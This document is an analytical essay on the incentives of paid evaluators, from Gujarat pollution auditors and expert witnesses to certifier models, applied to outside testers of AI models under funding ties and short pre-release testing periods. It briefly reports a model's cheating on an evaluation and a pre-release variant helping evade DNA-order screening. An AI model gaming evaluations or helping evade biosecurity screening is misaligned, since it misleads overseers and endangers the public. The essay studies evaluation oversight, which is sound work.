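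Every expert in the experiment had to give a score, and the scores moved toward what the supposed client wanted, so the experiment measured favourable answers. A survey by some of the same researchers is more relevant to caveats. In *Static-99R Reporting Practices in Sexually Violent Predator Cases*, Chevalier, Boccaccini and colleagues asked 109 experts how they report and interpret Static-99R scores. Those who usually worked for the defence were more likely to favour practices that convey the lowest possible risk. Experts can evidently choose the context around a number, as well as the number, to suit a client. The survey does not establish that working for the defence causes this habit, because lawyers may seek out experts who already have it.

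### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Duflo and colleagues tested a remedy with the pollution regulator of Gujarat, an industrial state in western India where highly polluting plants have had to submit a yearly environmental audit since 1996. The plants in the study hired and paid private firms to audit them.

Under strict rules, the regulator certified the auditors, could decertify them for false reports, and barred any firm from auditing the same plant for more than three years running. But it thought the audits were useless and barely reviewed them. Plants said they paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper one at a typical textile plant cost around 40,000, so many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

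The experiment ran through 2009 and 2010 and covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. About half carried on as before. For the others, the researchers made four changes:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
- They paid the auditors from a central pool, at a flat 45,000 rupees per audit.
- They had independent engineering colleges repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, unannounced and usually within a couple of weeks.
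- In the second year they tied pay to accuracy, so that the more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end, the colleges also took readings at a sample of plants under the old system, so the researchers could compare what auditors had written with what the plants were emitting.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulate matter, a form of air pollution. In the re-checks, 59% did. Auditors reported 73% of plants as being between three-quarters of the limit and the limit, but only 19% were in that range when re-checked. If plants had been aiming to just meet the limit, the re-checks would have shown the same bunching. They did not, so Duflo and colleagues concluded that auditors were making up readings. Some plants were much cleaner than reported, probably because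 auditors who skipped the measurement wrote down a narrow pass by default.

The reforms reduced the share of reports in that band to 39%, still well above the 14% that the re-checks found at the same group of plants. Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported 29% of readings as within the limit, and the reforms cut this by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they too reported more pollution where the new rules applied, so the improvement did not depend on better auditors signing up.

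Plants polluted less once auditors reported more honestly. About six months after the last audit visits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system than at the others. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study from J-PAL, the researchers' own network, puts the reduction at 28%. The reduction came almost entirely from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. The worst polluters had the most to lose from honest reports because the regulator kept its harshest penalties, such as cutting off a plant's electricity, mainly for extreme violations.

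In terms of the condition, random assignment and central payment lowered g, and the re-checks raised d. The researchers introduced the changes together, so they could not measure the effect of each one separately. Reported pollution jumped at the start of the second year, when accuracy pay began, which suggests that this pay had its own effect. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on each other. A reputation for leniency would still win business if re-checks were the only change, and an auditor who was simply paid more could keep the extra money and go on inventing readings.

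Gujarat later adopted much of the package. According to 3ie (2019), a funder of the research, the regulator approved random allocation of auditors, a fixed fee and re-checks by academic auditors in 2012 and put them into effect in January 2015. J-PAL adds that software now assigns the auditors and that plants pay the fixed fee. Plants therefore still pay for their audits but can no longer choose the auditor or negotiate the price. The experiment did not test this arrangement, because the researchers had raised the money for the central pool themselves.

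The Gujarat auditors gave false favourable answers, so their reports are only indirect evidence about decisive ones. An auditor who had taken no sample could have said so, but many apparently wrote down a number instead. The audit's fixed format called for readings, so nobody can tell how much they did this to please the plant and how much to complete the form.

### Reputation and lawsuits

Defenders of auditee-pays arrangements reply that an examiner's reputation is worth more than any client. *An empirical analysis of changes in the relative timeliness*, a study of rating agencies, sets out the argument that the business depends so heavily on investors' confidence that no single fee could justify risking it. In the condition's terms, L is so large that even a small chance of detection is enough. But the study also notes that several papers, including the one by Jiang and colleagues, have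 found that who pays affects the level of ratings.

DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam (2002), in *Do Non–Audit Service Fees Impair Auditor Independence?*, tested whether financial auditors are more lenient with companies that pay them more for consulting and other services. An auditor who has substantial doubt that a company can stay in business should include a warning, known as a going-concern opinion, in the audit report. Companies do not want this warning, so if fees for other services made auditors lenient, auditors who earned more from them should issue fewer warnings. DeFond and colleagues found no significant association between the two. They found none with audit fees or total fees either, and the result held under several other methods. They argue that the threat of lawsuits and a damaged reputation outweighs what an auditor could gain by obliging the client.

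Of the studies described here, this one comes closest to testing whether payment leads evaluators to drop qualifications, because a going-concern opinion is a statement of doubt about a company's survival. But it cannot separate the pull toward a favourable report from the pull toward a clean one, since leaving out the warning makes the report both. It could also miss many smaller concessions that don't affect whether the auditor issues a warning.

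Later research has been mixed. Geiger, Basioudis and DeLange studied financially distressed companies in Australia and found that auditors with higher non-audit fees were less likely to issue going-concern opinions. These auditors may have been lenient, or their consulting work may have taught them which companies would recover, as the profession has long argued.

The American and Indian results are compatible, because d and L can differ so much between professions. When a listed company collapses soon after a clean audit, the collapse exposes the missing warning, and investors can sue. The Gujarat auditors answered to a regulator that hardly looked at their reports. AI evaluators are closer to the Gujarat auditors in this respect. If an evaluator wrongly reports that a model cannot help someone build a weapon, nothing may reveal the mistake for years. But the field is small, and news of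 a proven deception would spread quickly. Duflo and colleagues accept that reputation works better in markets with few auditors, but think American experience shows that it is not enough without oversight.

### Who funds AI evaluators

*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* (2026) traced every evaluation mentioned in 75 system cards to the organisation that carried it out and to that organisation's funders. Of the 519 evaluations, 68% were internal. The other 166 or so came from a small group of outside evaluators who work for several developers, and developers sometimes fund the evaluators who help test their models. Funding for outside evaluation comes largely from a few philanthropic, corporate and government sources, and is more concentrated than would be expected by chance. The mapping relies on what evaluators and funders disclose, and it cannot show whether funding changed any conclusions.

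METR has gone further than most to cut such ties. According to NPR, it doesn't take money from AI companies' employees either. But METR has disclosed that its free use of the companies' products and its work on unreleased models give it an incentive to maintain "a cordial relationship with AI companies". It works from a shared research centre, Constellation, which also hosts some AI company staff. It has also disclosed that some people on one of its projects had close personal relationships with employees of AI companies. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the safety consultancy Adelard, told NPR that such overlaps are hard to avoid because people with the necessary expertise will usually have crossed paths.

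For METR, then, V is access instead of income. An evaluator of unreleased models cannot work without a developer's permission, and few developers build such models. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the AI Futures Project, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power". Still, METR publicly criticized Anthropic in May 2026, and the company gave it near-staff access by October. This is only one case, but it suggests that criticism does not always end the relationship.

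Accenture has both an evaluation fee and other business with Anthropic at stake. In September, Anthropic named Accenture its first embedded evaluator, meaning one that works inside the company with access similar to an employee's. Anthropic will pay for the work directly, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. In December 2025, Anthropic (2025) had already announced a joint business group with Accenture to sell its Claude models to large companies, and said that about 30,000 Accenture staff would be trained on Claude. NPR found no mention of the possible conflict in either company's press release about the evaluation. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with the developer they assess.

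Side business with a client can give an evaluator a reason to soften its report. Suppose a consulting firm earns $10 million from an evaluation contract and expects $500 million from a partnership with the same client. If a harsh report raised the chance of losing the partnership by one percentage point, it would cost the firm $5 million on average, or half the value of the contract. But a large firm also has more to lose if it is caught softening a report, since thousands of other clients rely on its word. Outsiders can't tell which effect is larger for Accenture, and the arrangement alone is not evidence that it has softened anything.

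Anthropic could not easily hire a big firm that has no such ties. It also lists the accounting and consulting firms Deloitte and PwC among its commercial partners. Tom's Guide reports that Anthropic is discussing trials with nonprofits that would use their own money, and that the company accepts that standards for funding evaluators are not yet settled.

### Which remedies change the condition

Koivula and Tlaie propose that developers pay into a common fund, run by an independent nonprofit, which would select and pay the evaluators. Each company might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, or roughly $10 million to $50 million at 2025 spending levels. Evaluators would move to a different developer after a set period.

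A fund like this would break the link between one developer's opinion of a report and the evaluator's next contract, so g should fall sharply, though not to zero if the developer could still turn an evaluator away. Plants in the Gujarat experiment had to accept the auditor they were randomly assigned, but a developer that only contributes money has not agreed to do the same. Rotation helps less than one might expect. Gujarat already limited how long an auditor could stay with a plant, but an auditor known for leniency could always find another plant.

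The evaluators would depend on the fund. Koivula and Tlaie suggest that the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own industry body, start it, with leading AI companies providing most of the money. If contributions are voluntary, a company that dislikes the findings can stop paying, and whoever picks the evaluators will know that. A compulsory levy would remove this threat, but the pressure to give decisive answers would remain if the fund's managers rehired the evaluators whose verdicts are easiest to use.

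Philanthropic money keeps developers out of the decision, but Koivula and Tlaie consider it unpredictable and too small for the task. It also comes from few sources, and an evaluator with only two or three possible funders has reason to please them. A foundation that worries about AI catastrophes might be readier to renew a grant that produces alarming results. In that case V × g would reward findings that the developer dislikes, and the evaluator could exaggerate its findings to keep its funding, just as others soften theirs.

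Government testers do not need contracts from developers. Thurnherr and colleagues credit them with independence and access to classified information, but note that they are expensive and can be slow to build skills in a new field. Government testers still need developers to give them access, unless a law compels it. Their budgets depend on politicians, who may want a domestic AI industry to succeed or want an answer in time for a decision.

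Accreditation raises the penalty, L, because a certified auditor can lose the certificate. Brundage and colleagues recommend a programme that would certify AI auditors at several levels and hold them to account. But a larger penalty has little effect when detection is unlikely. In the first invented example, doubling L to $6 million raises the expected penalty from $60,000 to $120,000, far below the $600,000 gain. The Gujarat auditors falsified their readings even though the regulator could withdraw their certificates.

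Brundage and colleagues also propose an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the PCAOB, with the power to revoke accreditation. It could raise d as well as L, but re-checking an AI evaluation is harder than taking a second sample from a chimney. The overseer would need the same version of the model, and because results vary from run to run, a modest difference would not prove that the evaluator had softened anything. Reading a random sample of complete files might work better. The overseer could compare the transcripts, discarded runs and early drafts with the published conclusion to find both softened findings and missing caveats. It would have to treat an unsupported clean verdict as a fault in itself, because if it punished only missed dangers, evaluators would protect themselves by attaching warnings to everything.

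Somebody also has to pay the overseer. Brundage and colleagues want AI companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers to fund independent checks on the quality of audits, but voluntary contributions from the companies would make the overseer depend on them, just as auditors do. Overseers might also start to collude with the auditors whose work they re-check. Duflo and colleagues warn of this risk in the longer run, and they followed their own reforms for only two years.

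## Why confident answers win clients and attention

Even a fund with no stake in the result may prefer the evaluators whose reports are easiest to use. Suppose evaluation work is split evenly between firms that write decisive reports and firms that write qualified ones, and the ratio of decisive to qualified work grows by a factor of 1.5 each year. After five years the ratio is 1.5⁵, or about 7.6 to 1, and the decisive firms do 88% of the work. This can happen without any firm changing how it writes or any client asking for a favourable answer.

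These numbers are invented, and the outcome depends on whether people who buy advice prefer it to be decisive. Psychologists have tested this in experiments, and economists have worked out what a profit-seeking certifier would reveal.

### Advisers who compete for buyers

Radzevick and Moore (2011), in *Competing to Be Certain (But Wrong)*, studied people who sold advice to other participants. In Moore's experiment, the buyers guessed people's weights from photographs. According to an earlier press account, *Humans prefer cockiness to expertise*, buyers could see how confident each adviser was before choosing one, but not which weights the adviser favoured.

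The more confident advisers found more buyers from the start, and advisers gave increasingly precise answers as the game went on. In later rounds buyers tended to avoid advisers who had been wrong, but their preference for confidence outweighed this.

Advisers are overconfident if they are right less often than they claim, such as when they are 80% sure of each answer but right 60% of the time. Radzevick and Moore found that advisers were overconfident, and that this helped them sell, both when they competed and when each had a single customer. Competition made them more overconfident. According to the press account, advisers did not give increasingly precise answers when buyers could only take or leave one person's advice.

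Nobody in this market had a reason to prefer a high weight or a low one, so the experiment measured the pull toward decisive answers separately from any pull toward favourable ones. That makes it more relevant to missing caveats than most research on auditors and expert witnesses. Buyers also learned during the game that some advisers had been wrong, yet they still favoured confident ones. The clients of an AI evaluator may wait years to learn of a mistake, so a bad record will probably do even less to correct the market.

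Price and Stone (2004), in *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers*, asked college students to evaluate two fictional financial advisers who had judged how likely each of several stocks was to rise. One adviser was moderate and reasonably well calibrated, meaning that about 70% of the stocks given a 70% chance would rise. The other made more extreme judgements and was overconfident. Students tended to prefer the extreme adviser in all three experiments, and in two of them the advisers' confidence influenced how knowledgeable students thought the advisers were. Treating confidence as a sign of knowledge is often reasonable, because people who know more can usually be more precise, but an adviser can also sound confident without knowing more.

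Competition can produce extreme forecasts even if buyers don't care about confidence. LeCompte summarises a theoretical model by Lichtendahl and Winkler (2007) in which a forecaster's reward depends on rivals' accuracy as well as the forecaster's own. Suppose two evaluators both believe there is a 70% chance that a model will cross some threshold within a year, and the next contract goes to the evaluator whose forecast turns out closer. If both say 70%, they tie, and each has an even chance of the contract. If one says 80% instead, it wins whenever the model crosses the threshold, which is 70% of the time. Its rival then has a reason to say 90%, and so on up to 100%. At that point, neither gains by lowering its forecast, because the lower forecast would win only 30% of the time.

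### Uncertain advice and hesitant advisers

An adviser can sound sure when forecasting a wide range, or hesitant when forecasting a single figure. In *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?*, Gaertig and Simmons (2018) separated the adviser's manner from the certainty of the advice. Across 11 studies, 4,806 participants received advice about uncertain events, such as the results of sports matches, and made their own forecasts. They then rated the advice or, in some studies, chose between two advisers.

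Participants marked down advisers who said they were "not sure", but not those who gave a range of outcomes or a numerical probability, or who said that one event was "more likely" than another. Chicago Booth's *Why Uncertain Advice Might Be Better Than Overconfidence* reports one exception, which is that people disliked it when a confident-seeming adviser added "probably". When participants chose directly between advisers, most leaned toward the one whose advice included uncertainty. Gaertig and Simmons concluded that "Advisors benefit from expressing themselves with confidence, but not from communicating false certainty".

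In later experiments, Gaertig and Simmons (2023) tested whether people would use an adviser's forecast in place of their own. In all but one study, participants were more likely to do so when the forecast came with a confidence interval, although the difference was not always statistically significant.

METR could have reported its lowest estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol as "we aren't sure, but the horizon may be about 11 hours" or as "the horizon is 11 hours, with a 95% interval of 5 to 40". The experiments suggest that readers would think less of the first version, even though the second tells them more about the uncertainty.

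van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, tested whether showing uncertainty costs the source its readers' trust. They ran five experiments, one of them on the BBC News website. As AI Impacts' *Paper Summary* puts the result, numerical uncertainty made people less confident in the number itself but did not make them lose trust in whoever supplied it. The Nuffield Foundation's *Uncertainty about facts can be reported without damaging public trust in news* notes that experts and journalists had long assumed the opposite. Van der Bles told the foundation that uncertain estimates "get reported as absolutes".

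This is good news for an evaluator that cares about its reputation, but less so for its client. A developer that wants to use an 11-hour estimate to settle an argument about safeguards needs people to believe the number. If the interval makes readers doubt the number, it weakens the developer's case even though the evaluator's reputation doesn't suffer. The developer may therefore prefer a report without the interval, even if the public wouldn't.

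Together, the experiments support the view that people reward advisers who seem confident, and that competition encourages advisers to claim more confidence than they can justify. They don't support the broader claim that people want certainty, because putting a range or a probability on a figure seems to hurt an adviser little, if at all.

Extreme or precise judgements won buyers in the two older studies, while Gaertig and Simmons found that uncertain advice did at least as well as certain advice. One possible explanation for the conflict is that a person's weight is a fact that an adviser with a good eye may judge precisely, whereas nobody can know the result of next week's match, so certainty about it sounds like bluffing. If so, the demand for decisive answers will be strongest where clients believe a better evaluator could have found the answer, as many probably do about a model's capabilities.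 None of these experiments involved professional buyers of technical advice, who may be better at spotting a bluff or may need a single figure to satisfy a rule.

### What a monopoly certifier reveals

So far the advisers have responded to what buyers like. Lizzeri's *Information revelation and certification intermediaries* (1999) examines what a certifier without rivals would reveal if it wanted only to make money. In his model, a seller knows a product's quality but buyers don't. The certifier can discover the quality and announces in advance what it will charge and disclose. Buyers can see whether a seller has a certificate, and pay what they expect the product to be worth.

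Suppose that quality is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and that buyers assume an uncertified product is worth 0. The certifier issues a certificate that shows only that the seller bought one. If every seller buys it, certified products are worth 1/2 on average, so buyers pay 1/2 for each. A seller without a certificate gets nothing, so even the seller with the worst product will pay a fee of up to 1/2. The certifier can charge every seller that amount and keep the whole value of the market.

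Buyers never get to test their harsh assumption about uncertified products, because every seller is certified. The certifier can make that assumption more realistic by failing the worst 1% of sellers. A product that passes is then worth 0.505 on average, and an uncertified one 0.005. The difference is 0.5, so the certifier can still charge that much, and it loses only the fees of the sellers it fails.

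The certifier would earn much less if it published exact quality. Its best fee would be 1/4, which only sellers with quality above 1/2 would pay. Buyers would value the rest at 1/4, their average quality, so a seller at exactly 1/2 would gain just enough from a certificate to cover the fee. The certifier would earn an average of 1/8 per seller, a quarter of what it earns by revealing nothing.

In the second case, quality is spread evenly between −1 and 1, where a negative value means that a buyer is better off without the product. A certificate that reveals nothing is now worthless, because the average product is worth 0. The certifier has to screen out some sellers. If it passes every product with quality above k, a pass is worth (1 + k)/2 and a share (1 − k)/2 of sellers earn one, so the average revenue per seller is

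(1 + k)/2 × (1 − k)/2 = (1 − k²)/4

This is largest when k is 0, so the certifier reveals only whether a product does more good than harm, and charges 1/2 for a pass.

| Range of quality | What the certifier reveals | Best fee | Share of sellers who pay | Average revenue per seller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | Nothing | 1/2 | All | 1/2 |
| 0 to 1 | Exact quality | 1/4 | Half | 1/8 |
| −1 to 1 | Nothing | 0 | Irrelevant | 0 |
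| −1 to 1 | Pass or fail | 1/2 | Half | 1/4 |
| −1 to 1 | Exact quality | 1/2 | A quarter | 1/8 |

The certifier in this model never lies or favours any seller. It gives a coarse verdict because good and mediocre sellers will then pay the same fee to avoid being taken for the worst. A safety certificate for AI models could be profitable for the same reason, even if nearly every model passed, as long as customers treated uncertified models as dangerous.

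Competition among certifiers can lead them to reveal everything, as Lizzeri shows. In the first case, if a rival certifier publishes exact quality for the same fee, sellers above 1/2 switch because the uninformative certificate understates their quality. The average quality of the remaining sellers falls to 1/4, so those above 1/4 switch too, and this continues until the first certificate is worth nothing.

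In Moore's market, by contrast, competition made advice worse. Moore's buyers saw only how confident each adviser was, whereas Lizzeri's buyers know exactly what each certificate means and can rely on it, so a more informative one is worth more to good sellers. Relying parties in AI are often closer to Moore's buyers, since they can't easily tell a well-supported "safe" verdict from a hasty one. Competition may not lead to full disclosure even among honest certifiers. In Fazeli's model in *Competition in Certification Markets* (2019), one certifier sets a high standard and its rival sets a minimal one.

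Lizzeri's result also depends on what the seller knows. AI developers often bring in evaluators because they are unsure what a model can do. *How to Sell Hard Information* (Haghpanah, Ali and colleagues, 2020) points out that Lizzeri's certifier would earn nothing from a seller who didn't know the product's quality, because buyers could infer nothing from that seller's refusal to be tested. In the paper's own model, the seller starts out uninformed, outsiders can't see whether a test took place, and the seller can hide the result. A certifier that wants to maximize its guaranteed revenue then uses a noisy test with many possible scores rather than a simple pass or fail.

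A certifier may even profit by giving more detail. *Selling Evidence Bit by Bit* (Haghpanah, Lin and Siegel, 2026) gives the example of a plot of land with a 3/4 chance of being stable enough to build on. The land is worth 1 if stable and 0 if not, so buyers who expect no test pay 3/4. An owner who secretly buys an accurate report has a 3/4 chance of good news, which raises the price by 1/4, so the report is worth 3/16 to the owner. An engineer who charges more than that for the report risks selling nothing.

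Now suppose the land is unstable only if it has sinkholes and is poorly compacted, and each problem has a one-half chance. The engineer can sell a separate report on each for just under 1/8. Whatever buyers expect, an owner who hasn't bought both reports gains by buying another, so the engineer is sure to sell both and earn almost 1/4. Dividing the information into more, smaller reports keeps raising the engineer's guaranteed revenue, and in the limit the reports reveal the asset's full value. A profit motive therefore doesn't always favour a single verdict.

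### When coarse grades inform the public better

A certifier might also give coarse verdicts for the public's benefit. Harbaugh and Rasmusen (2018), in *Coarse Grades*, consider a certifier, such as a nonprofit, that wants buyers to estimate quality as accurately as possible. Certification is voluntary and takes each seller some time and effort. A mediocre seller won't make that effort to be publicly graded as mediocre, but may apply for a "pass" that better sellers also receive.

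Suppose again that quality is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and that certification costs the seller 0.4. Under exact grading, a seller with quality 0.7 would net 0.3. Only sellers above 0.8 apply, so buyers value uncertified products at 0.4, and this seller does better by not applying. Under pass/fail grading with a cutoff of 0.5, a product that passes is worth 0.75 and an uncertified one 0.25. The gain of 0.5 exceeds the cost, so the seller applies.

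The next table compares the schemes at this cost, using Harbaugh and Rasmusen's formulas. The error is the average squared difference between a product's true quality and the buyers' estimate.

| Scheme | Sellers who apply | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| No certification | None | 0.083 |
| Exact grades | Above 0.8 | 0.043 |
| Pass/fail | Above 0.5 | 0.021 |
| "Honours": a pass, with exact grades for the best | Above 0.4 | 0.011 |

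Pass/fail halves the error of exact grading, even though it discards information about every seller that applies. With this spread of quality, exact grades inform buyers better than pass/fail once certification costs less than about 0.31. But Harbaugh and Rasmusen prove that some coarse scheme, either pass/fail or honours, always does better than exact grading alone.

If labels use coarse grades to attract participants, mandatory labels should not need them. Harbaugh and Rasmusen found grading data for 174 voluntary environmental labels in OECD countries, and only five gave exact grades or more than a few levels. All five mandatory labels they found gave fine or exact grades. In the US, the voluntary Energy Star label shows only that a product has met a standard, while the mandatory EnergyGuide label gives its actual energy use. The difference fits this explanation, though five mandatory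 labels are a small sample.

*Can Information Imprecision Be Valuable?*, by Biswas, Koufopoulos and Thakor, models credit rating agencies that issue coarse ratings to maximise revenue. In the model, this coarseness may still benefit society, and more competition among agencies can help or do harm.

Much AI evaluation is voluntary too, so the argument could justify some imprecision in what evaluators publish. A developer might give access to an evaluator that promises to publish only "below the threshold" and refuse one that would publish how close the model came. The public would then learn more from the imprecise report, because the precise one would never be written. This justification would no longer apply if the law required the testing.

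It also doesn't justify leaving out uncertainty. Harbaugh and Rasmusen's certifier measures quality perfectly, so a pass is always true even though some detail is withheld. An AI evaluator that says "below the threshold" when its interval spans the threshold claims to know something it doesn't. A coarse scheme can avoid this by adding a third grade, "inconclusive", although developers might be reluctant to apply if they expected to receive it.

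### The appeal of dramatic findings

Lizzeri's certifier and Moore's advisers sell to customers. Evaluators also compete for attention, and Leicht argues in *The AI Eval Political Economy*, written when OpenAI's o1 was recent, that attention favours alarming results. He says findings about "what new, crazy, scary thing a new model can do" play well with the media, with founders and on social media. This pressures evaluators to choose tests that could produce such findings and to emphasise those findings.

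According to Leicht, it is much harder to communicate how often a model misbehaves than whether it can. At best, the public might distinguish between a model that "could" do something (any rate above 0%), one that "can" (above 10%) and one that "will" (above 90%). A 1% rate makes almost as good a headline as a 50% rate, so an evaluator gets little reward for measuring the rate carefully. The answer that spreads is decisive because it leaves out the rate and the test conditions.

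He thinks that developers benefit as well. A finding that a model can plan deceptively, or help with a cyberattack, implies that the model is powerful. Developers can also influence which findings people see by choosing what access to grant and what to include in system cards. An alarming result can therefore help a developer, depending largely on its consequences. A frightening score that triggers no safeguards can help attract investors, while one that crosses a threshold may delay a launch.

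Leicht also observes that many prominent evaluators share funders with policy groups that campaign for evaluations. He presents this as a political weakness that opponents will exploit, but he doesn't show that funders reward alarm.

The essay offers no data, and the evidence elsewhere is mixed. Leicht's account fits the alarm on social media over METR's shaky estimate for Claude Mythos Preview and the line "Pace of progress has doubled" in coverage of METR's study of Anthropic.

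GPT-5.6 Sol fits Leicht's argument less well. Its cheating was a dramatic finding, but most reports on it kept METR's caveats. METR's overall conclusion was undramatic, and OpenAI's system card presented the model as below the "High" threshold instead of advertising it as dangerous. Anthropic's August risk report, which METR thought understated the acceleration, is also the opposite of what Leicht would expect from a company that profits from alarm.

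These examples come from one evaluator and two developers and show what happened to findings after publication. The pressure Leicht describes would begin earlier, when evaluators decide what to test. A fairer check would compare the coverage and funding that followed alarming and reassuring results from similar tests, and examine whether evaluators then changed what they tested.

Leicht expects alarming findings to lose their effect over time. If evaluators describe capabilities as dangerous and the models then cause no visible harm, sceptics can accuse them of crying wolf and dismiss later, better-founded warnings. To prevent this, he wants evaluations to lead to clear recommendations, from "don't release this at all" to "release this with no limitations", which someone other than the evaluator could make. He also wants each result labelled to show whether it concerns the current model or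 the direction of the technology. The label would add a qualification that headlines often lack. The recommendations, however, would require a more decisive answer, and whoever wrote them would need to avoid claiming more than the tests had established.

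## Launch dates and short testing periods

How much an evaluator can establish depends partly on how long it has access to the model. Before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it agreed to give SecureBio five business days to test the model's abilities in biology. SecureBio narrowed its assessment and ended up with only four days, according to NPR. AEF-1, a voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted, says an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days.

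Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, a group that studies AI capabilities, told NPR that outside evaluators often get just 10 to 14 days' notice before a public release, and he expects the problem to get worse. In April, SecureBio (2026) had about a week to test two pre-release versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The model scored at or near the top on tests of knowledge, but SecureBio called its results on longer practical tasks "less conclusive".

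The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI was giving its staff and outside testers days to evaluate its newest models, instead of the months they once had. One person who had tested GPT-4 told the paper that testers found some dangerous capabilities only after two months. OpenAI answered that automated tests and other efficiencies had shortened the work, and that it tested its models thoroughly for catastrophic risks. Automation lets an evaluator fit more runs into a day, but it helps less with a capability that testers find only after weeks of trying different approaches.

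### How much a clean record proves

Suppose an evaluator repeatedly asks a model for help that it should refuse, and counts any help as a failure. If the true failure rate is p and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing no failure in n runs is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which that chance drops to 5%, which gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If the true rate were above the bound, a clean record would occur less than one time in 20. For large n, the bound is roughly 3/n.

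| Runs, none with a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures in 10,000 requests at that rate | Chance of a clean record if the model fails 1 time in 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | About 2,600 | 82% |
| 20 | 14% | About 1,400 | 67% |
| 100 | 3% | About 300 | 13% |
| 300 | 1% | About 100 | 0.2% |

An evaluator could truthfully report "no failures found" whether the tests ruled out a failure rate of 2% or left open one of 25%, and a reader could not tell which from those words alone. The same bound applies to tests of capabilities, so a model that fails all ten attempts to break into a test network might still succeed about a quarter of the time.

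Even the number of runs can overstate the evidence. Suppose an evaluator runs ten tasks 30 times each, and the model behaves the same way on every run of a given task. The 300 runs then provide no more evidence about other tasks than ten runs would, so the bound is 26% instead of 1%.

Evaluators spend part of any testing period on preparation, so a small cut in time can mean a large cut in runs. In a hypothetical example, an evaluator needs three days to connect a model to its tests and fix faults, then completes 20 runs a day. A five-day period leaves time for 40 runs, and a clean record gives a bound of 7%. Losing one day halves the runs and doubles the bound to 14%. With 20 days, the evaluator completes 340 runs and the bound falls below 1%.

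### Weaker attempts, narrower scope and loose ends

More runs do not help much if the evaluator has not drawn out the model's full ability. This work, called elicitation, includes writing better prompts, connecting the model to suitable software, letting it work for longer and sometimes training it further. A model might break into a network in 1% of attempts with basic tools, but in 20% after an evaluator has spent two weeks improving them. An evaluator with one week could make 300 attempts and measure the 1% rate quite accurately, while an attacker with several months would get closer to 20%.

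A short testing period can lead to weak elicitation, which usually makes a model look less capable than it is. The evaluation can therefore produce a favourable answer even if nobody has softened the findings.

A launch date can also push evaluators towards decisive answers, though less directly. An honest evaluator with four days should attach more caveats to its conclusion than one with 20, and SecureBio has a policy of disclosing how long it had access and how any shortage of time probably affected its judgement. But the developer has to decide by the launch date whether to release the model. If the report is inconclusive, the developer can still go ahead, unless it has promised to treat that result as a reason to wait. An evaluator who expects this may feel pushed either to give a clear warning or to raise no concerns.

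The order of testing also determines which findings can influence a release. In SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), the pre-release tests measured what the model could do with OpenAI's biological content filters switched off. SecureBio tested the biology safeguards only after OpenAI had released the model to a limited set of trusted organisations. GPT-5.6 Sol refused 66% of high-risk prompts, compared with over 90% for the best models. This result came too late for the first release, though OpenAI could still use it before a wider one. Shortage of time may not explain the order of the tests. France's national institute for AI evaluation, in a paper summarised by UK AISI, recommends that evaluators with limited time and access first work out which results matter to the decision.

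Unexpected results take time to follow up. One failure in 20 runs is compatible with a true failure rate anywhere from about 0.1% to 25%, and the evaluator also has to check whether the test software caused the failure.

SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) shows what a longer schedule allowed. One test measures whether a model will help evade the screening that DNA suppliers use to catch dangerous orders. OpenAI trains its models to refuse such requests and also runs separate filters that block them. With the filters off, earlier pre-release models had still refused every request, but an early variant of GPT-6.2 Astra refused only 2.1%.

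SecureBio had received access on October 26 and delivered its preliminary findings on October 30. OpenAI sent updated variants on November 6, and the one with its filters off now refused every request. SecureBio delivered its final report on November 13, four days before the release. The variants with full safeguards had refused throughout, so ordinary users would probably not have encountered the fault. The fault still mattered because attackers can sometimes get past filters, and OpenAI can switch them off for trusted customers.

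Under the terms SecureBio got for GPT-6 Astra, its access would have ended on October 29, the day before it delivered those preliminary findings. It might have found the fault anyway by running that test first. But it could not have checked the repair, which arrived on the tenth business day.

Developers' own figures can also change after launch. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, reported on September 4 that OpenAI had raised some of GPT-6 Astra's published results and was still changing others. Corrections don't prove that testing was hurried, and publishing them is better than leaving the errors. But a customer who already made a decision based on the first version may never see them.

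### Drug approvals before a deadline

In 1992, Congress let the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) charge drug companies fees, and the agency committed to finishing most reviews by a set deadline. In *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008), Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn found that approvals then bunched in the weeks before the deadline. Compared with drugs approved at other times, those approved in the last two months before a deadline had 5.5 times the odds of later being withdrawn for safety reasons (95% confidence interval 1.3 to 27.8) and 4.4 times the odds of later receiving a "black-box" warning, the FDA's strongest.

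The FDA disputed the data. Carpenter and his colleagues corrected errors in it and published new estimates, but maintained that approvals just before a deadline were still associated with more safety problems. The original ratios were already imprecise, given the wide interval, and the corrections make them a poor guide to the size of the effect. Carpenter and other colleagues reported the association again in a 2012 study and suggested that deadlines may cut short the last stage of deliberation.

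Haste may not be the whole explanation. Drugs that raise difficult questions take longer to review, so they may collect near the deadline and cause more trouble afterwards even if nobody rushes.

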